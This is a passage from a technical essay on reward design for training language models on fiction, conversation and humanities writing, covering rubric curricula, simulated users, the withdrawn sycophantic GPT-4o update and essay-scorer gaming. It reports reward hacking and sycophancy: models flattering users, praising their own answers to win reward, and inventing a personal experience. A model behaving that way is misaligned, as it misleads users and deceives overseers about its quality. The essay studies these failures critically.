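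For N = 2, the researchers prove that the gap equals the average difference in quality between two stories multiplied by the amount by which the judge's accuracy exceeds one half. This accuracy gives more weight to pairs with larger differences. If two versions of the ladder story always differ by 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the judge picks the better one 70% of the time, the gap is 0.2 × (0.7 − 0.5) = 0.04. If the judge is right only 57.5% of the time, the gap is 0.015, a small gain that training can repeat at every step.

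In an idealized training update with a small step, average quality rises by an amount proportional to the gap. This doesn't guarantee that real training will work, and it holds only while the gap stays positive for the stories the updated policy writes.

### A curriculum of criteria

In Rubric Curriculum RL, a frozen copy of the starting model provides the reward, so the method needs no human labels and no stronger judge. The frozen copy compares every pair of rollouts on one criterion at a time. Training begins with one criterion, whether the story follows the prompt, and adds another every 100 steps until there are 13, the last being originality. The newest criterion gets half the weight, and the older ones share the other half equally.

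Suppose the policy has written four ladder stories and three criteria are active. One story beats two of the other three on the newest criterion, character depth, but only one of the three on each older criterion:

reward = 1/2 × 2/3 + 1/4 × 1/3 + 1/4 × 1/3 = 0.5

The researchers train with Dr. GRPO, which computes a story's advantage by subtracting the group's average reward from the story's own. The average is always 0.5, and this story's reward is also 0.5, so its advantage is zero. The extra weight on character depth makes up for the story's weaker results on the other two criteria. With equal weights, its reward would be 4/9, or about 0.44, and the update would make the story less likely.

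The researchers based the 100-step interval on an experiment in which they trained each model on a single criterion. The models kept improving on their criterion for all 200 steps, but the overall quality of their stories peaked at around step 100 and then fell. Switching criteria is meant to end training on each one before story quality starts to fall.

The main experiments used Qwen3-4B and 200 prompts. The researchers measured progress with FictionBench, a benchmark in which GPT-5.2 compares a trained model's stories with the untrained model's. With a fixed rubric and absolute scores, the win rate leveled off early at 55–65%, while the training reward kept climbing. With the curriculum, it was still rising after 1,000 steps and reached about 75%. Final results for the variants show which parts of the method matter:

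| Reward | Win rate over the untrained model |
| --- | --- |
| Fixed rubric, absolute scores | 57.5% |
| Curriculum, absolute scores | 55.7% |
| Fixed rubric, comparisons | 69.6% |
| Curriculum, comparisons | 73.9% |
| The same, without extra weight on the newest criterion | 72.1% |
| The same, with the criteria in three random orders | 73.9–81.0% |

Most of the improvement came from using comparisons. The curriculum added about four points when combined with comparisons and nothing without them, and the extra weight on the newest criterion added less than two. A FictionBench run covers only 40 pairs of stories, so differences this small may be noise. The planned order, which taught basic skills before style, did no better than random orders.

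On medical advice the pattern was reversed. The curriculum brought most of the gain, and comparisons added only about one point. The researchers argue that absolute scores work well there because a judge can reliably check whether an answer lists a drug's side effects, but not whether a character has depth.

Three professional annotators with creative writing experience also compared 500 pairs of stories each, without knowing which model had written which. They preferred the trained model's story 70.5% of the time. Its advantage was smallest on coherence, at 61.5%. This is good evidence that the model improved by its own judgments, but not evidence for the curriculum, because the annotators never compared its stories with those from the fixed rubric.

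### Rubrics that rank expert writers above models

Using a model to judge its own stories can only train the policy to satisfy the taste the model already has. *Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin and colleagues, Meta, October 2026) gives a reason to distrust that taste. The researchers removed one section from each of a set of well-written academic papers, had GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 4.8 write replacements, and asked the same two models which version was better. The models preferred the replacement in 63.5% to 84.6% of cases, depending on the combination of writer and judge. With rubrics generated by GPT-5.6, the model-written version always scored higher.

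The remedy is to choose rubrics by how well they recognize experts:

1. Take passages by expert writers and split each into an opening and a continuation.
2. Have a model write its own continuation of the same opening.
3. Have one language model write rubrics, score both continuations, and let a second model revise the instructions for writing rubrics so that the expert's lead grows. Repeat this several times.
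4. Train the policy with the resulting rubrics, then look for new rubrics on which it still loses to the experts.

For the academic papers, the first rubrics were long checklists of content, so they favored attempts to summarize the whole paper. The revised rubrics instead rewarded selective, concise writing.

For fiction, the researchers took passages from out-of-copyright books and removed any that a model could recite. They trained Qwen3.5-27B to continue each story from where the passage ended. On a scale where the original author scores 10, its rubric score rose from 2.8 to 8.2, ahead of Claude Opus 5 at 6.8. In a blind comparison, the trained model's continuation beat the untrained model's 19 times and lost once.

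Both results are weaker than they look. The researchers did the blind comparison themselves and describe it as a small preliminary study. The rubric score came from a different judge than the one used in training, but it used the same story rubrics. For academic papers, the researchers trained in several rounds, and the first round raised the score on its own rubrics from 8.1 to 11.0 but lowered the score on the next round's rubrics from 10.4 to 7.0. They ran only one round for stories, so nobody knows how the model would do on new rubrics.

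The trained model's style also moved in a direction that the rubric score didn't reflect:

| Measure | Original authors | Before training | Rubric only | Rubric and program |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average words per sentence | 17.1 | 13.4 | 27.1 | 19.7 |
| Semicolons per 100 words | 0.91 | 0.15 | 1.44 | 0.93 |
| Paragraphs | 6.9 | 5.1 | 3.6 | 5.7 |
| Rubric score | 10.0 | 2.8 | 8.2 | 8.2 |

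With the rubric alone, the model wrote far longer sentences and used more semicolons than the original authors, possibly because a rubric built to separate old books from model text can reward signs of old prose as well as signs of skill. In the last column, a program also measures such features and rewards the policy for matching the original passage. This brought most of the features closer to the authors' values without lowering the rubric score.

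The judge has to be good enough to use the rubric. With the learned story rubrics, three stronger judges scored the authors' continuations above a model's, but Qwen3.5-27B still scored the model's higher.

### Loss of diversity

Training on a single idea of good writing can make all of a policy's stories alike, which harms training as well as readers. If all eight ladder stories are equally good, the first factor in the generation-verification gap is zero, and even a perfect judge can't improve the policy.

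A drop in entropy can be an early sign that a policy's writing is losing variety. In *Rubric Curriculum RL*, the policy trained on a fixed rubric ended with 73% of its initial entropy, and the one trained with the curriculum kept 93%. A score for repeated phrases rose from 11.5 to 13.6 with the fixed rubric and fell to 7.5 with the curriculum. Both measures concern wording, so they could miss a policy that varies its sentences but ends every story about a borrowed ladder with estranged neighbors reconciling. Developers can detect this by sampling a few dozen stories for one prompt before and after training and having people count the different plots and endings.

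The researchers tried two direct remedies, and both lowered the FictionBench win rate from 73.9%. A bonus for rollouts whose internal representation in the model differed from those of the rest of the group lowered it to 60.0%, although it slightly raised the score on a benchmark that asks for ten required elements in each story. A penalty for drifting away from the starting model lowered it to 50.5%, so the trained model was no better than the untrained one.

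### Judges and readers

A policy can learn to write prose that model judges rate highly but people dislike. The simplest precaution is to test it with judges from a different family than the one used in training. Rubric Curriculum RL used a Qwen judge in training, then tested the policy on a second benchmark with judges from three other companies. The trained model's stories beat the untrained model's 69.3% of the time according to GPT-5.2, 65.4% according to DeepSeek V3.2 and 59.2% according to Claude Opus 4.5. But when Claude scored the stories individually against a rubric, the trained model scored slightly lower than the untrained one, 40.0 points to 40.8.

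This rules out the possibility that Qwen models merely favor each other's writing, but most language models could still share a preference that readers don't. Li and colleagues at Meta found that GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 4.8, which come from competing companies, both preferred model-written sections of academic papers to the experts' originals. Model judges may be less biased about fiction, but their agreement can't show whether readers would agree with them.

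Developers need more reader comparisons to detect a smaller improvement. If readers prefer the new policy's stories 70% of the time, about 50 comparisons give an 80% chance of detecting that preference at the usual 5% significance level. If they prefer them 55% of the time, the same chance requires about 800. Developers can therefore check whether training has worked at all with a few hours of reading, but choosing between two similar rewards takes a much larger study.

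## Rewarding conversation

The effect of a reply in a conversation may only show several turns later. For example, a tutor's question can seem unhelpful until the student has answered it. The quality of a conversation also depends on the user. *SimulatorArena* (Dou, Galley and colleagues, 2025) contains 909 conversations in which people got help from one of nine language models with a mathematics problem or a piece of writing. Of the pairs of people who wrote about the same topic with the same model, 78.5% gave it different ratings, and 41.9% differed by more than one point out of ten. In 12 of 34 pairs who worked on the same mathematics problem with the same model, only one person reached the right answer.

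People can also like a reply that is bad for them, such as one that flatters them or agrees with a mistake.

### Scoring a reply or the whole conversation

Suppose a user wants to write to a neighbor who hasn't returned a ladder. Reply A is a finished message in a stern tone. Reply B asks whether the user wants to stay on good terms with the neighbor. The user expected a message, so they give A 7 out of 10 and B 4. But A's message is too harsh, and after two rewrites the user gives the whole conversation a 5. After B, the user answers the question, gets a suitable message and gives the whole conversation a 9.

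| Reward | Reply A | Reply B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rating of the next turn | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| Rating of the whole conversation | 0.5 | 0.9 |

If these are the only two rollouts in a GRPO group, the next-turn reward gives A an advantage of +1 and B an advantage of −1, and the whole-conversation reward reverses the signs. The next-turn reward trains the policy to guess what the user wants, while the whole-conversation reward trains it to ask. HealthBench has the same limitation as the next-turn reward, because it grades only the next reply in its medical conversations.

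A whole-conversation reward also penalizes a good question if the policy follows it with a poor message. Li and colleagues at Meta describe two earlier methods that address this. CollabLLM samples several continuations after a reply and uses their outcomes to estimate the reply's long-term value. For example, if three continuations of reply A score 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4, and three of reply B score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, the estimates are the averages, 0.5 for A and 0.7 for B. SWEET-RL learns a separate advantage for each turn, using information available only during training.

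### A verifier that reads the transcript

The simplest way to score a conversation is to give the finished transcript to an LLM judge. Dou and colleagues had GPT-4o rate their transcripts on the same scale as the users. Its ratings correlated with the users' at 0.83 for mathematics and 0.89 for writing. These correlations are between averages over 27 groups, such as all conversations in which one model helped with problems of one difficulty level. Averaging removes much of the noise, but GRPO has to compare individual conversations.

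A judge reading a transcript can also miss what annoyed the person in the conversation. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play customers of an airline or a shop on tasks from τ-bench, a benchmark for customer service agents. GPT-5.1 rated the same conversations. It overestimated how human the agent seemed by 55% of the rating scale, and also overestimated customers' willingness to use the agent again. A constant error wouldn't affect GRPO, but GPT-5.1 rated replies as natural even when people found them robotic, so its ratings would give a policy little reward for becoming less robotic.

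τ-bench's own checker, which compares the final state of a database with the expected one, disagreed with the customers too. They considered the task successful in 70.6% of the conversations that the program failed, and unsuccessful or only partly successful in 33% of those it passed. Some of this disagreement may come from errors in the benchmark, and some from customers who couldn't see that the agent had changed the wrong record. But the program also gives the same score to a completed task and to a request that the agent correctly refused, and it doesn't measure how pleasant the conversation was.

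### A simulated user's feelings as the reward

To train on whole conversations, developers need someone to play the user in every rollout. A group of eight rollouts with up to ten turns each could require 80 user messages for one prompt, so another language model normally plays the user. This model can also supply the reward.

In *RLVER*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025) used this method at Tencent to train a model to give emotional support. They wrote 500 scenarios, each with a persona, a background, a goal for the conversation and a hidden intention. After every reply, the simulator reasons about how the reply made its character feel, updates an emotion score between 0 and 100, and writes the next message. The conversation ends when the character's goal is met, when the score falls to zero or after ten turns. The reward is the final score divided by 100, so a conversation that ends at 80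 earns 0.8 even if the score dropped to 35 along the way.

Wang and colleagues call this reward verifiable because the simulator derives each change in emotion from written reasoning about the character and the conversation. In practice the simulator is a learned verifier, since DeepSeek-V3 writes the reasoning and no program can check whether a real person would feel the same way.

They trained Qwen2.5-7B to think before each reply and tested it with simulated users:

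| Model | Emotional support | Everyday chat |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B before training | 13.3 | 37.8 |
| Trained with GRPO | 72.0 | 53.0 |
| Trained with PPO | 79.2 | 62.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, for comparison | 82.4 | 83.3 |

With PPO, the policy's score on competition mathematics fell only slightly, from 77.8 to 76.6. Thinking before each reply helped on emotional support, where policies trained without it scored 61.7 with PPO and 68.3 with GRPO.

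DeepSeek-V3 played the users in both training and testing, so the policy may have learned what pleases DeepSeek-V3's characters in particular. This makes the rise from 13.3 to 79.2 less impressive. In everyday chat, which wasn't part of the training, the policy remained about 21 points behind Gemini.

Training with a more demanding user simulator produced a worse policy. Wang and colleagues built a simulator that revealed less about the user's needs and accepted 33.1% of the policy's strategies instead of 52.4%. The PPO policy trained with it scored 66.4 on the ordinary test. Even when the demanding simulator ran the test, this policy scored 44.7, while the one trained with the easier simulator scored 59.6. The researchers suggest that a strict, reserved user gives a weak policy too little feedback to find better strategies. Mathematics problems that are too hard for the policy have the same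 effect.

Training also led the policy to praise users more and express more empathy, a category that includes agreeing with the user's view. It still rarely gave advice. This may be what a distressed person needs, but the reward measures only how the character feels, so it can't distinguish comfort from flattery. If the user with the missing ladder wrongly believed that the neighbor had stolen it, agreeing might well raise the score.

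*Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) compares training assistants on a user simulator's own assessment of each reply with training them on an external judge's assessment. Assistants trained on the simulator's assessments met more items on a checklist of user requirements, and their training took less compute. The assistants had only 1.5 billion parameters, so this is early evidence for taking the reward from the simulator.

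### Simulated users with tests as the reward

A simulated user doesn't have to decide the reward. In October 2026, Li and colleagues at Meta introduced AutoInteract, which uses simulated users to write the conversation and leaves the scoring to an automatic checker. It works in four steps:

1. A language model learns to imitate users from logs of real people working with coding agents. The researchers improve its instructions by comparing its next message with what the real user wrote, and build profiles of users who differ in traits such as vagueness and how often they push back.
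2. The simulator takes a programming task that already has tests and spreads its requirements over several turns. It can see the reference solution and the tests, so that its requests stay consistent with them, but it must not reveal them.
3. The software keeps a conversation only if the model to be trained scores at most 40% on the tests and a stronger model scores at least 70%. Conversations that fail this or other checks go back for up to five revisions.
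4. During reinforcement learning, the policy reads the conversation up to the last user message and writes only the final reply. For self-contained problems, the reward is the share of tests that its code passes.

The policy never interacts with the simulator during training, so it can't learn to flatter the simulator. It also can't learn when to ask a question, because the earlier turns are already written.

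The researchers compared this with ordinary reinforcement learning on the same tasks in their original, single-turn form. The table shows the percentage of tasks that each of two Qwen3.5 models solved. The last column is for tasks in which the model fixes software while a simulated user responds.

| Model and training | Single-turn problems | Multi-turn problems | Software with a simulated user |
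| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4B, none | 36.8 | 23.0 | 6.0 |
| 4B, original tasks | 37.1 | 36.7 | 17.0 |
| 4B, AutoInteract | 42.8 | 43.2 | 20.6 |
| 27B, none | 60.9 | 37.2 | 34.9 |
| 27B, original tasks | 61.2 | 38.0 | 27.1 |
| 27B, AutoInteract | 60.8 | 50.6 | 38.5 |

The most convincing result is the larger model's 13.4-point gain on multi-turn problems with AutoInteract, which didn't affect its single-turn score. Training on the original tasks barely helped it. The 3.6-point gain in the last column amounts to only about eight of 218 runs. Although the larger model solved more tasks after AutoInteract, it was no easier to work with, since the simulated users had to correct it slightly more than before.

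Realistic users contributed little to the 4B model's multi-turn score. When the researchers replaced the learned users with one fixed set of instructions, the score fell only from 43.2 to 42.7, although the model's results on software worsened more. Presenting each task in a single turn lowered the score to 29.2. Using an LLM judge instead of the tests to select the conversations lowered it to 34.4 and caused the largest average drop across the three benchmarks.

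AutoInteract suits conversations that end in something a program can check. It doesn't work for emotional support conversations, where the reward still has to come from a judge or a user.

### How well simulated users predict real ones

A language model that is only told to play a user does it badly. In Dou and colleagues' mathematics conversations, people's messages averaged 15.5 words and GPT-4o's averaged nearly 90. When given a profile of how a particular person interacts, GPT-4o wrote much shorter messages. The correlation between the ratings assistants got from simulated conversations and people's ratings also rose, from 0.61 to 0.77 for mathematics and from 0.55 to 0.70 for writing, again calculated over 27 groups. A simulated mathematics conversation cost 9 cents, compared with $5.33 for one with a person. But the researchers took each profile from that person's real conversation,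 which a developer wouldn't have for a new user.

Zhou and colleagues tested 31 simulators on the same customer service tasks as their human participants. They combined behavior, task outcomes and ratings into an index from 0 to 100. People compared with other people scored 92.7, and the best simulator scored 76.0. Simulated customers gave more details at once, were more polite and rarely complained when the agent made a mistake. As a result, the agent solved up to 77.8% of tasks with simulated customers and 63.6% with people. The participants were also playing a role, so customers who stand to lose their own money may be even harder for the agent to help.

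Better models weren't reliably better simulators, and the problem is hard to fix with instructions. When Zhou and colleagues told GPT-5-mini how real customers behave, some of its habits became more human, but its index score fell from 70.9 to 64.6. Training seems more promising. *MIMESIS* (2026) reports that training a simulator on 13 kinds of realistic behavior raised its score from 73.9 to 80.2 on what appears to be the same index.

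An LLM judge is a poor test of whether a simulator is realistic. In *ToolTurns* (2026), a judge scored simulated users higher on quality than the users in reference dialogues (0.851 vs. 0.772). *ToolTurns* attributes this partly to longer conversations and partly to the simulators' cooperative, wordy style, the same flaw Zhou and colleagues found.

The most direct test of a user simulator is to train an assistant with it and then give the assistant to people. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) did this with a language model playing the user. The assistant's reward rose during training, but people preferred it to the untrained assistant only 50.6% of the time (± 4.2 points).

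This result is compatible with the correlation of 0.77 in *SimulatorArena* because Dou and colleagues used simulators to rank existing assistants that hadn't trained against them. A policy in training, by contrast, can adapt to whatever its simulator overrates. Developers can get an early warning of this by testing the policy with a different simulator. In the 2026 experiments, assistants tested this way showed the same failure to generalize as they did with people.

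### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

Ratings from real users avoid the problem of imitation, but they are hard to use in training. A thumbs-up applies to only one reply, and reinforcement learning needs scores for thousands of new rollouts, so developers usually train a reward model to predict the ratings. The ratings come only from users who choose to give them, and they record what a user thought at that moment.

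In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, that showed how rewarding a model for its conversation can go wrong. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger, urged them to act impulsively and reinforced negative emotions. This tendency to please the user at the expense of honesty or good advice is called sycophancy.

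The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes involving memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. In an early assessment, OpenAI said that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It added that user ratings probably made the sycophancy worse because they can favor agreeable replies.

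A small calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose an honest reply scores 0.8 on the primary reward and 0.5 on predicted user ratings, and a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If user ratings make up 20% of the total, the honest reply wins 0.74 to 0.66. At 40%, the flattering reply wins 0.72 to 0.68. The order reverses once the weight passes one third. OpenAI hasn't published its actual weights or an experiment that isolates each change, so outsiders can't tell how much of the effect came from the ratings.

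Before the release, OpenAI's automatic evaluations of the update looked good, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behavior was slightly off, but the company had no test for sycophancy in its release process and went ahead because of the positive results from users. A test based on users' approval was unlikely to reveal that the model had learned to seek that approval.

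The release finished on Friday, April 25. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model wasn't behaving as intended. It changed the system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation) that night and began restoring the previous version of the model on Monday. A forum post, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), quotes the company's first explanation, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and hadn't fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

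In OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company promised to change its core training techniques and system prompts to steer the model away from sycophancy. A few days later it announced changes to its release process:

- Tests for sycophancy would become part of the review before each release.
- Problems with honesty, reliability or personality could block a release even when user tests looked good.
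- Hands-on testing by experts would count for more in the decision.
- Some updates would first go to volunteers who wanted to give direct feedback.

OpenAI still considered thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. It didn't say that it would stop using them as a reward.

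## Rewarding work in the humanities

A program can detect some mistakes in an essay on a poem or a war, such as a misquoted line or a wrong date, but an accurate essay can still be poor. How well a reward works for such essays depends on how much of their quality is a matter of checkable facts and on how much experts agree about the rest.

### Separating facts from judgment

Three tasks illustrate the line between what can and cannot be checked automatically in the humanities: interpreting Shelley's poem "Ozymandias", explaining the outbreak of the First World War, and assessing the argument that pointless suffering shows there is no good, all-powerful God.

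| Task | A program can check | A learned verifier with the sources can check | Needs judgment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Interpret the poem | Whether the quoted words appear in it | Whether the quoted lines support the claim | Whether the reading is original and matters |
| Explain the war | Dates and names | Whether a cited document supports the claim | How much weight each cause deserves |
| Assess the argument | Whether the conclusion follows, once someone has put the steps in formal logic | Whether the essay states the premises correctly | Whether the premises are plausible and the essay is fair to rival views |

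Even an accurate quotation can be bad evidence. An essay might quote "Look on my Works, ye Mighty, and despair!" to show that Shelley admired powerful kings. A text search would find the line and accept it. In the poem, though, the words appear on the pedestal of a ruined statue, which makes the boast ironic. A verifier with the whole poem in its prompt might detect this. *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning*, by Bhattarai, Boureima and colleagues, uses such a judge, which scores answers using source material that the policy never sees. For the history task, the judge could be given the diplomatic telegrams of July 1914.

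This argument about God is valid: if God would allow no pointless suffering, and some suffering is pointless, then no such God exists. A rollout that labels it invalid contains a mistake that a proof checker can catch. But philosophers mostly argue about whether any suffering is pointless, which a proof checker cannot settle.

Legal writing is easier to divide into criteria than literary criticism because rubric writers can draw on statutes and other professional standards, while literary critics have no statutes to use. Chen and colleagues describe rubrics based on such standards in their survey.

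*Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) compares versions of a 7-billion-parameter model that differ only in the reward used to train them, which gives some idea of what each part of a mixed reward contributes. On WritingBench, the model scored 50.4 before training, 53.2 when a judge gave one overall score, 57.9 with a rubric, and 58.4 with both. Adding programs that checked explicit constraints raised this to 59.3. The programs helped more on IFEval, a test of following explicit instructions, raising the score from 65.7 to 69.2. They covered only surface features such as length, required words and format, so most of the improvement in writing quality came from the learned verifier.

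### Rubicon

*Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors* (Huang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025) describes Rubicon, the best-known attempt to use rubrics to train a model on what its developers call humanities-centric tasks. The team, from Ant Group and Zhejiang University, collected over 10,000 rubrics written by people, by language models or by both. They trained Qwen3-30B-A3B, a 30-billion-parameter model, on about 5,000 samples selected from more than 900,000 forum questions, exam questions and conversations. To select the samples, they had the model answer candidate prompts before training and kept the prompts whose answers received middling scores.

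Each rubric has several criteria with their own scales and weights. Rubicon can combine the scores in ways that a weighted sum can't:

- **Veto.** Failing a critical criterion cancels the credit for all the others.
- **Saturation.** Once a score on one criterion passes a threshold, further improvement earns less.
- **Interaction.** The reward can depend on how two criteria combine.
- **Stretching.** Differences between high scores count for more, so that the reward still separates good answers from very good ones.

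The paper gives no formulas for these rules, but an invented example shows the effect of saturation. Suppose each point above 7 out of 10 counts for only a quarter of a point. An essay that scores 10 for style and 4 for evidence then gets 7.75 + 4 = 11.75, while one that scores 7 for each gets 14. A plain sum would give both essays 14, which would let the policy make up for weak evidence with ornate prose.

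Huang and colleagues developed one veto after early runs went wrong. They read rollouts with suspiciously high rewards and found two recurring tricks: praising the user's question and praising the answer itself. The veto gives zero to any answer that does either. They call it a deterministic filter, but the published version is a set of instructions for a language model, so it can make mistakes. They report that the veto made longer training possible, without giving figures. Someone training a model to answer history questions could likewise give zero to any answer that contains an invented quotation.

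Training has two stages because improving one skill weakened another, which the team calls the seesaw effect. A model trained only for creativity and empathy lost 5.9 points on IFEval and 6.0 on Collie, a test of writing under constraints. A model trained only to follow instructions lost 2.2 points on EQ-Bench3, a test of emotional intelligence. The team therefore trained the final model first to follow instructions, with programs and fixed rubrics as the reward, and then on creative and social tasks. The team says training on both together often lowered overall performance, but it publishes no scores for such a run and doesn't claim that training in stages is the definitive solution.

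### What the 5.2-point gain consists of

Rubicon's average over seven benchmarks rose from 65.3 to 70.5, a gain of 5.2 points:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Usual scorer | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Judgemark v2 | Judging creative writing | Statistics on the model's ratings | +13.0 |
| EQ-Bench3 | Emotional intelligence in role-play | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | +6.2 |
| IFScale | Following many instructions at once | Program | +6.1 |
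| Collie | Writing under constraints | Program | +4.5 |
| WritingBench | Writing on request | Language model | +4.5 |
| Creative Writing v3 | Fiction | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | +4.1 |
| IFEval | Following explicit instructions | Program | −1.9 |

None of these tests requires a model to interpret a text, explain a historical event or assess a philosophical argument. More than a third of the total gain comes from Judgemark. EQ-Bench's *Emotional Intelligence Benchmark for LLMs* describes an earlier version of this test, which measures how well a model grades other models' fiction. Without Judgemark, the average gain is 3.9 points, and Rubicon's lead over the much larger DeepSeek-V3 shrinks from 2.4 points to 1.5.

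Claude 3.7 Sonnet is the standard judge for two of the tests, according to EQ-Bench and Codesota's *EQ-Bench Creative Writing Benchmark v3*. Fein and colleagues found it a usable but imperfect judge of fiction. That finding is little evidence of how well it judges scholarship.

The writing gains hold up with a different judge. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications* retested the released Rubicon model with GPT-4.1 and found gains of 4.8 points on Creative Writing v3 and 3.3 on WritingBench. It also found losses of 2.7 points on IFEval and 2.2 on IFBench, which both test instruction following, so the two stages reduced the seesaw effect without removing it. The same researchers used their own reward to train Qwen3-30B-A3B on a mixture of instruction, writing and decision-making prompts, and the model improved on all five of their benchmarks. Their data and settings differed from Rubicon's, but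 the result suggests that separate stages aren't always necessary.

The published samples are a reason for caution too. One rubric asks for a plain narrative style, with short sentences and restrained emotion. The trained model, asked when it had felt most alive, described a solo trek through the Swiss Alps, including the line "My body was a symphony of ache", which is neither plain nor restrained. The untrained model had answered, truthfully, that it has no personal experiences. Rubicon's general rubric for creative and empathetic answers has criteria for emotional connection, insight and composition, but no separate criterion for whether the claims are true. A historian would need to add one, preferably as a veto that overrides the other scores.

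### What machine-scored student essays showed

Schools and testing companies faced a similar problem long before language models could judge essays. Their scoring programs measured features of the text and weighted them to predict the scores human raters would give. Ben-Simon and Bennett, in *Toward More Substantively Meaningful Automated Essay Scoring*, note that these programs may avoid some human errors, such as those caused by fatigue or by letting one strong impression influence the whole grade.

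The best-known trial took place in 2012. Nine companies tried to reproduce the scores people had given to more than 16,000 essays from six US states, according to a release published by Zeus News. An opinion piece in Education Week (2014) recalls that the programs matched human scores reasonably well. Les Perelman, a former director of writing at MIT, disputes this in *Critique of Mark D. Shermis and Ben Hamner* (2024), objecting that half the samples were one-paragraph answers and that the study never defined the writing ability it claimed to measure.

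Perelman and a group of students also built the BABEL Generator, a program that strings sophisticated words together into meaningless essays. One of these essays scored 5.4 out of 6, in the 90th percentile. Perelman reports in *BABEL Generator* that every scoring program they tried, including e-rater, gave consistently high scores. E-rater supplied one of the two scores for essays in the Graduate Record Exam. According to a commentary from the National Education Policy Center, the software favored long essays, many long paragraphs and rare words.

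The Educational Testing Service, which makes e-rater, responded with a detector. *Developing an e-rater Advisory to Detect Babel-generated Essays* (2018) reports that the detector could flag BABEL essays without harming a large set of honest ones, but acknowledges that BABEL is only one way to game a scorer. In *The BABEL Generator and E-Rater*, Perelman replied that the detector solved a problem that didn't exist, because no student could use his program during an exam.

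A policy in training has no such restriction, so BABEL's nonsense essays are a better guide to reinforcement learning than the agreement figures from 2012. Current language models would probably reject those essays. They are more likely to give a high score to a fluent essay with a fundamental mistake, like the model-written legal judgments in the Polish study that an LLM judge rated highly and the examiners failed.

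A grader can also agree well with experts on average and still make a consistent error. The press report *Flawed algorithms are grading millions of students’ essays* says that African American test-takers often did substantially better with expert human graders than with the automated grader e-rater. A verifier could similarly undervalue a school of criticism.

### Whether one verifier can serve rival schools

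Learned verifiers could be useful in the humanities even when experts disagree about which essay is best. Historians who disagree about the causes of a war can still agree that an essay misdates an ultimatum, ignores an obvious objection or misreports a rival's view. Language models can apply specific criteria like these fairly well. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei et al., 2026) compared three leading models with human graders on medical and science rubrics, and found that the models agreed with the graders about as well as graders agree with each other. A model may also judge essays better than it writes them, in which case its judgments can be used to train it to write better.

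The objection is that schools differ over the remaining part, which includes significance and originality, and a single reward has to favor one of them. Suppose a policy writes four close readings of "Ozymandias" and four readings that place the poem in the politics of its time. A critic who values close reading gives the close readings 9 and the historical ones 4, and a critic who values historical context gives them 5 and 9. The close readings average 7 and the historical ones 6.5. GRPO turns this half-point difference into advantages of +1 and −1. If the scores stay like this, the policy will eventually write only close readings, although one critic thought the historical ones excellent.

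Originality also suffers, because rubric writers can't list in advance what a new interpretation will say, and the past judgments used to train a verifier mostly concern conventional work. Critics of automated essay scoring worried years ago that it would make students' writing more uniform. The risk may be greater for a policy that gets most of its feedback on essays from one verifier, since students also have other teachers and readers.

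### Panels, several rubrics and reported disagreement

A panel of judges helps when the judges make different mistakes, but it doesn't help much when they share a bias or a faulty rubric. In Mahmoud and colleagues' experiments, even when the policy had been trained with a strong verifier, leading models that judged with the rubric preferred its answers to the untrained policy's. Leading models that judged without the rubric preferred the untrained policy's answers. The trained policy's answers had become more complete but less accurate, less concise and less relevant.

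A few human labels may improve the accuracy of language-model judges more than adding judges would. AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Evaluations*, from the National University of Singapore, reports that calibrating judges on five human-labelled datasets halved the maximum error of its best 14-model panel, to 1.2%. That experiment estimated the overall quality of models, which is easier than scoring a single essay. If critics disagree about what is good, someone must also choose whose labels to use for calibration.

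Another reply is to write one rubric for each school. Huang and colleagues found that relying on a single rubric risks exploitation, but that adding rubrics indiscriminately helps only marginally. The rubrics also need to come from people who know the schools. *Rubricon* (2026), an unrelated system despite its name, generates and refines rubrics automatically. It matched human-written rubrics better than the other methods in its tests, but the average correlation was only 0.428.

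If each reading of the poem gets the highest score any school gives it, instead of the average, both approaches score 9 and neither displaces the other. But the policy can then score well by exploiting only the weakest rubric. A safer option is to name the approach in the prompt and score the answer with that school's rubric. This teaches the policy to write well in either tradition, but not to decide which one suits the poem.

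Developers can also keep the disagreement instead of averaging it away. Model judges may hide some of it, because they seem to call fewer ties than people do. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications* compared answers to 150 prompts from before and after training. The majority verdict of three people was a tie in 41% of cases, compared with 23% for four language models. The people weren't experts and the prompts weren't about the humanities, but the difference suggests that model judges can report a preference where people consider the answers equally good.

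GRPO still requires a single number for each rollout. One solution is to train only on differences that all the schools recognize, so an essay with an invented quotation scores lower than one without, while the two readings of "Ozymandias" score the same. I expect this to produce careful essays, but it doesn't train the policy for significance or originality, the qualities we wanted a learned verifier to judge.

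There is little evidence for any of these replies, because Rubicon and the hybrid-reward experiments measured fiction, role-play, general writing and instruction-following, and Mahmoud and colleagues worked on medicine and science. For a direct test, researchers would ask scholars from rival schools to compare essays a model wrote before and after training, without telling them which is which, and report each school's preferences separately. If one school preferred the new essays 80% of the time and an equally large one 30%, the pooled figure of 55% would wrongly suggest that both schools saw a slight improvement.

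## Rewarding open-ended work without a judging model

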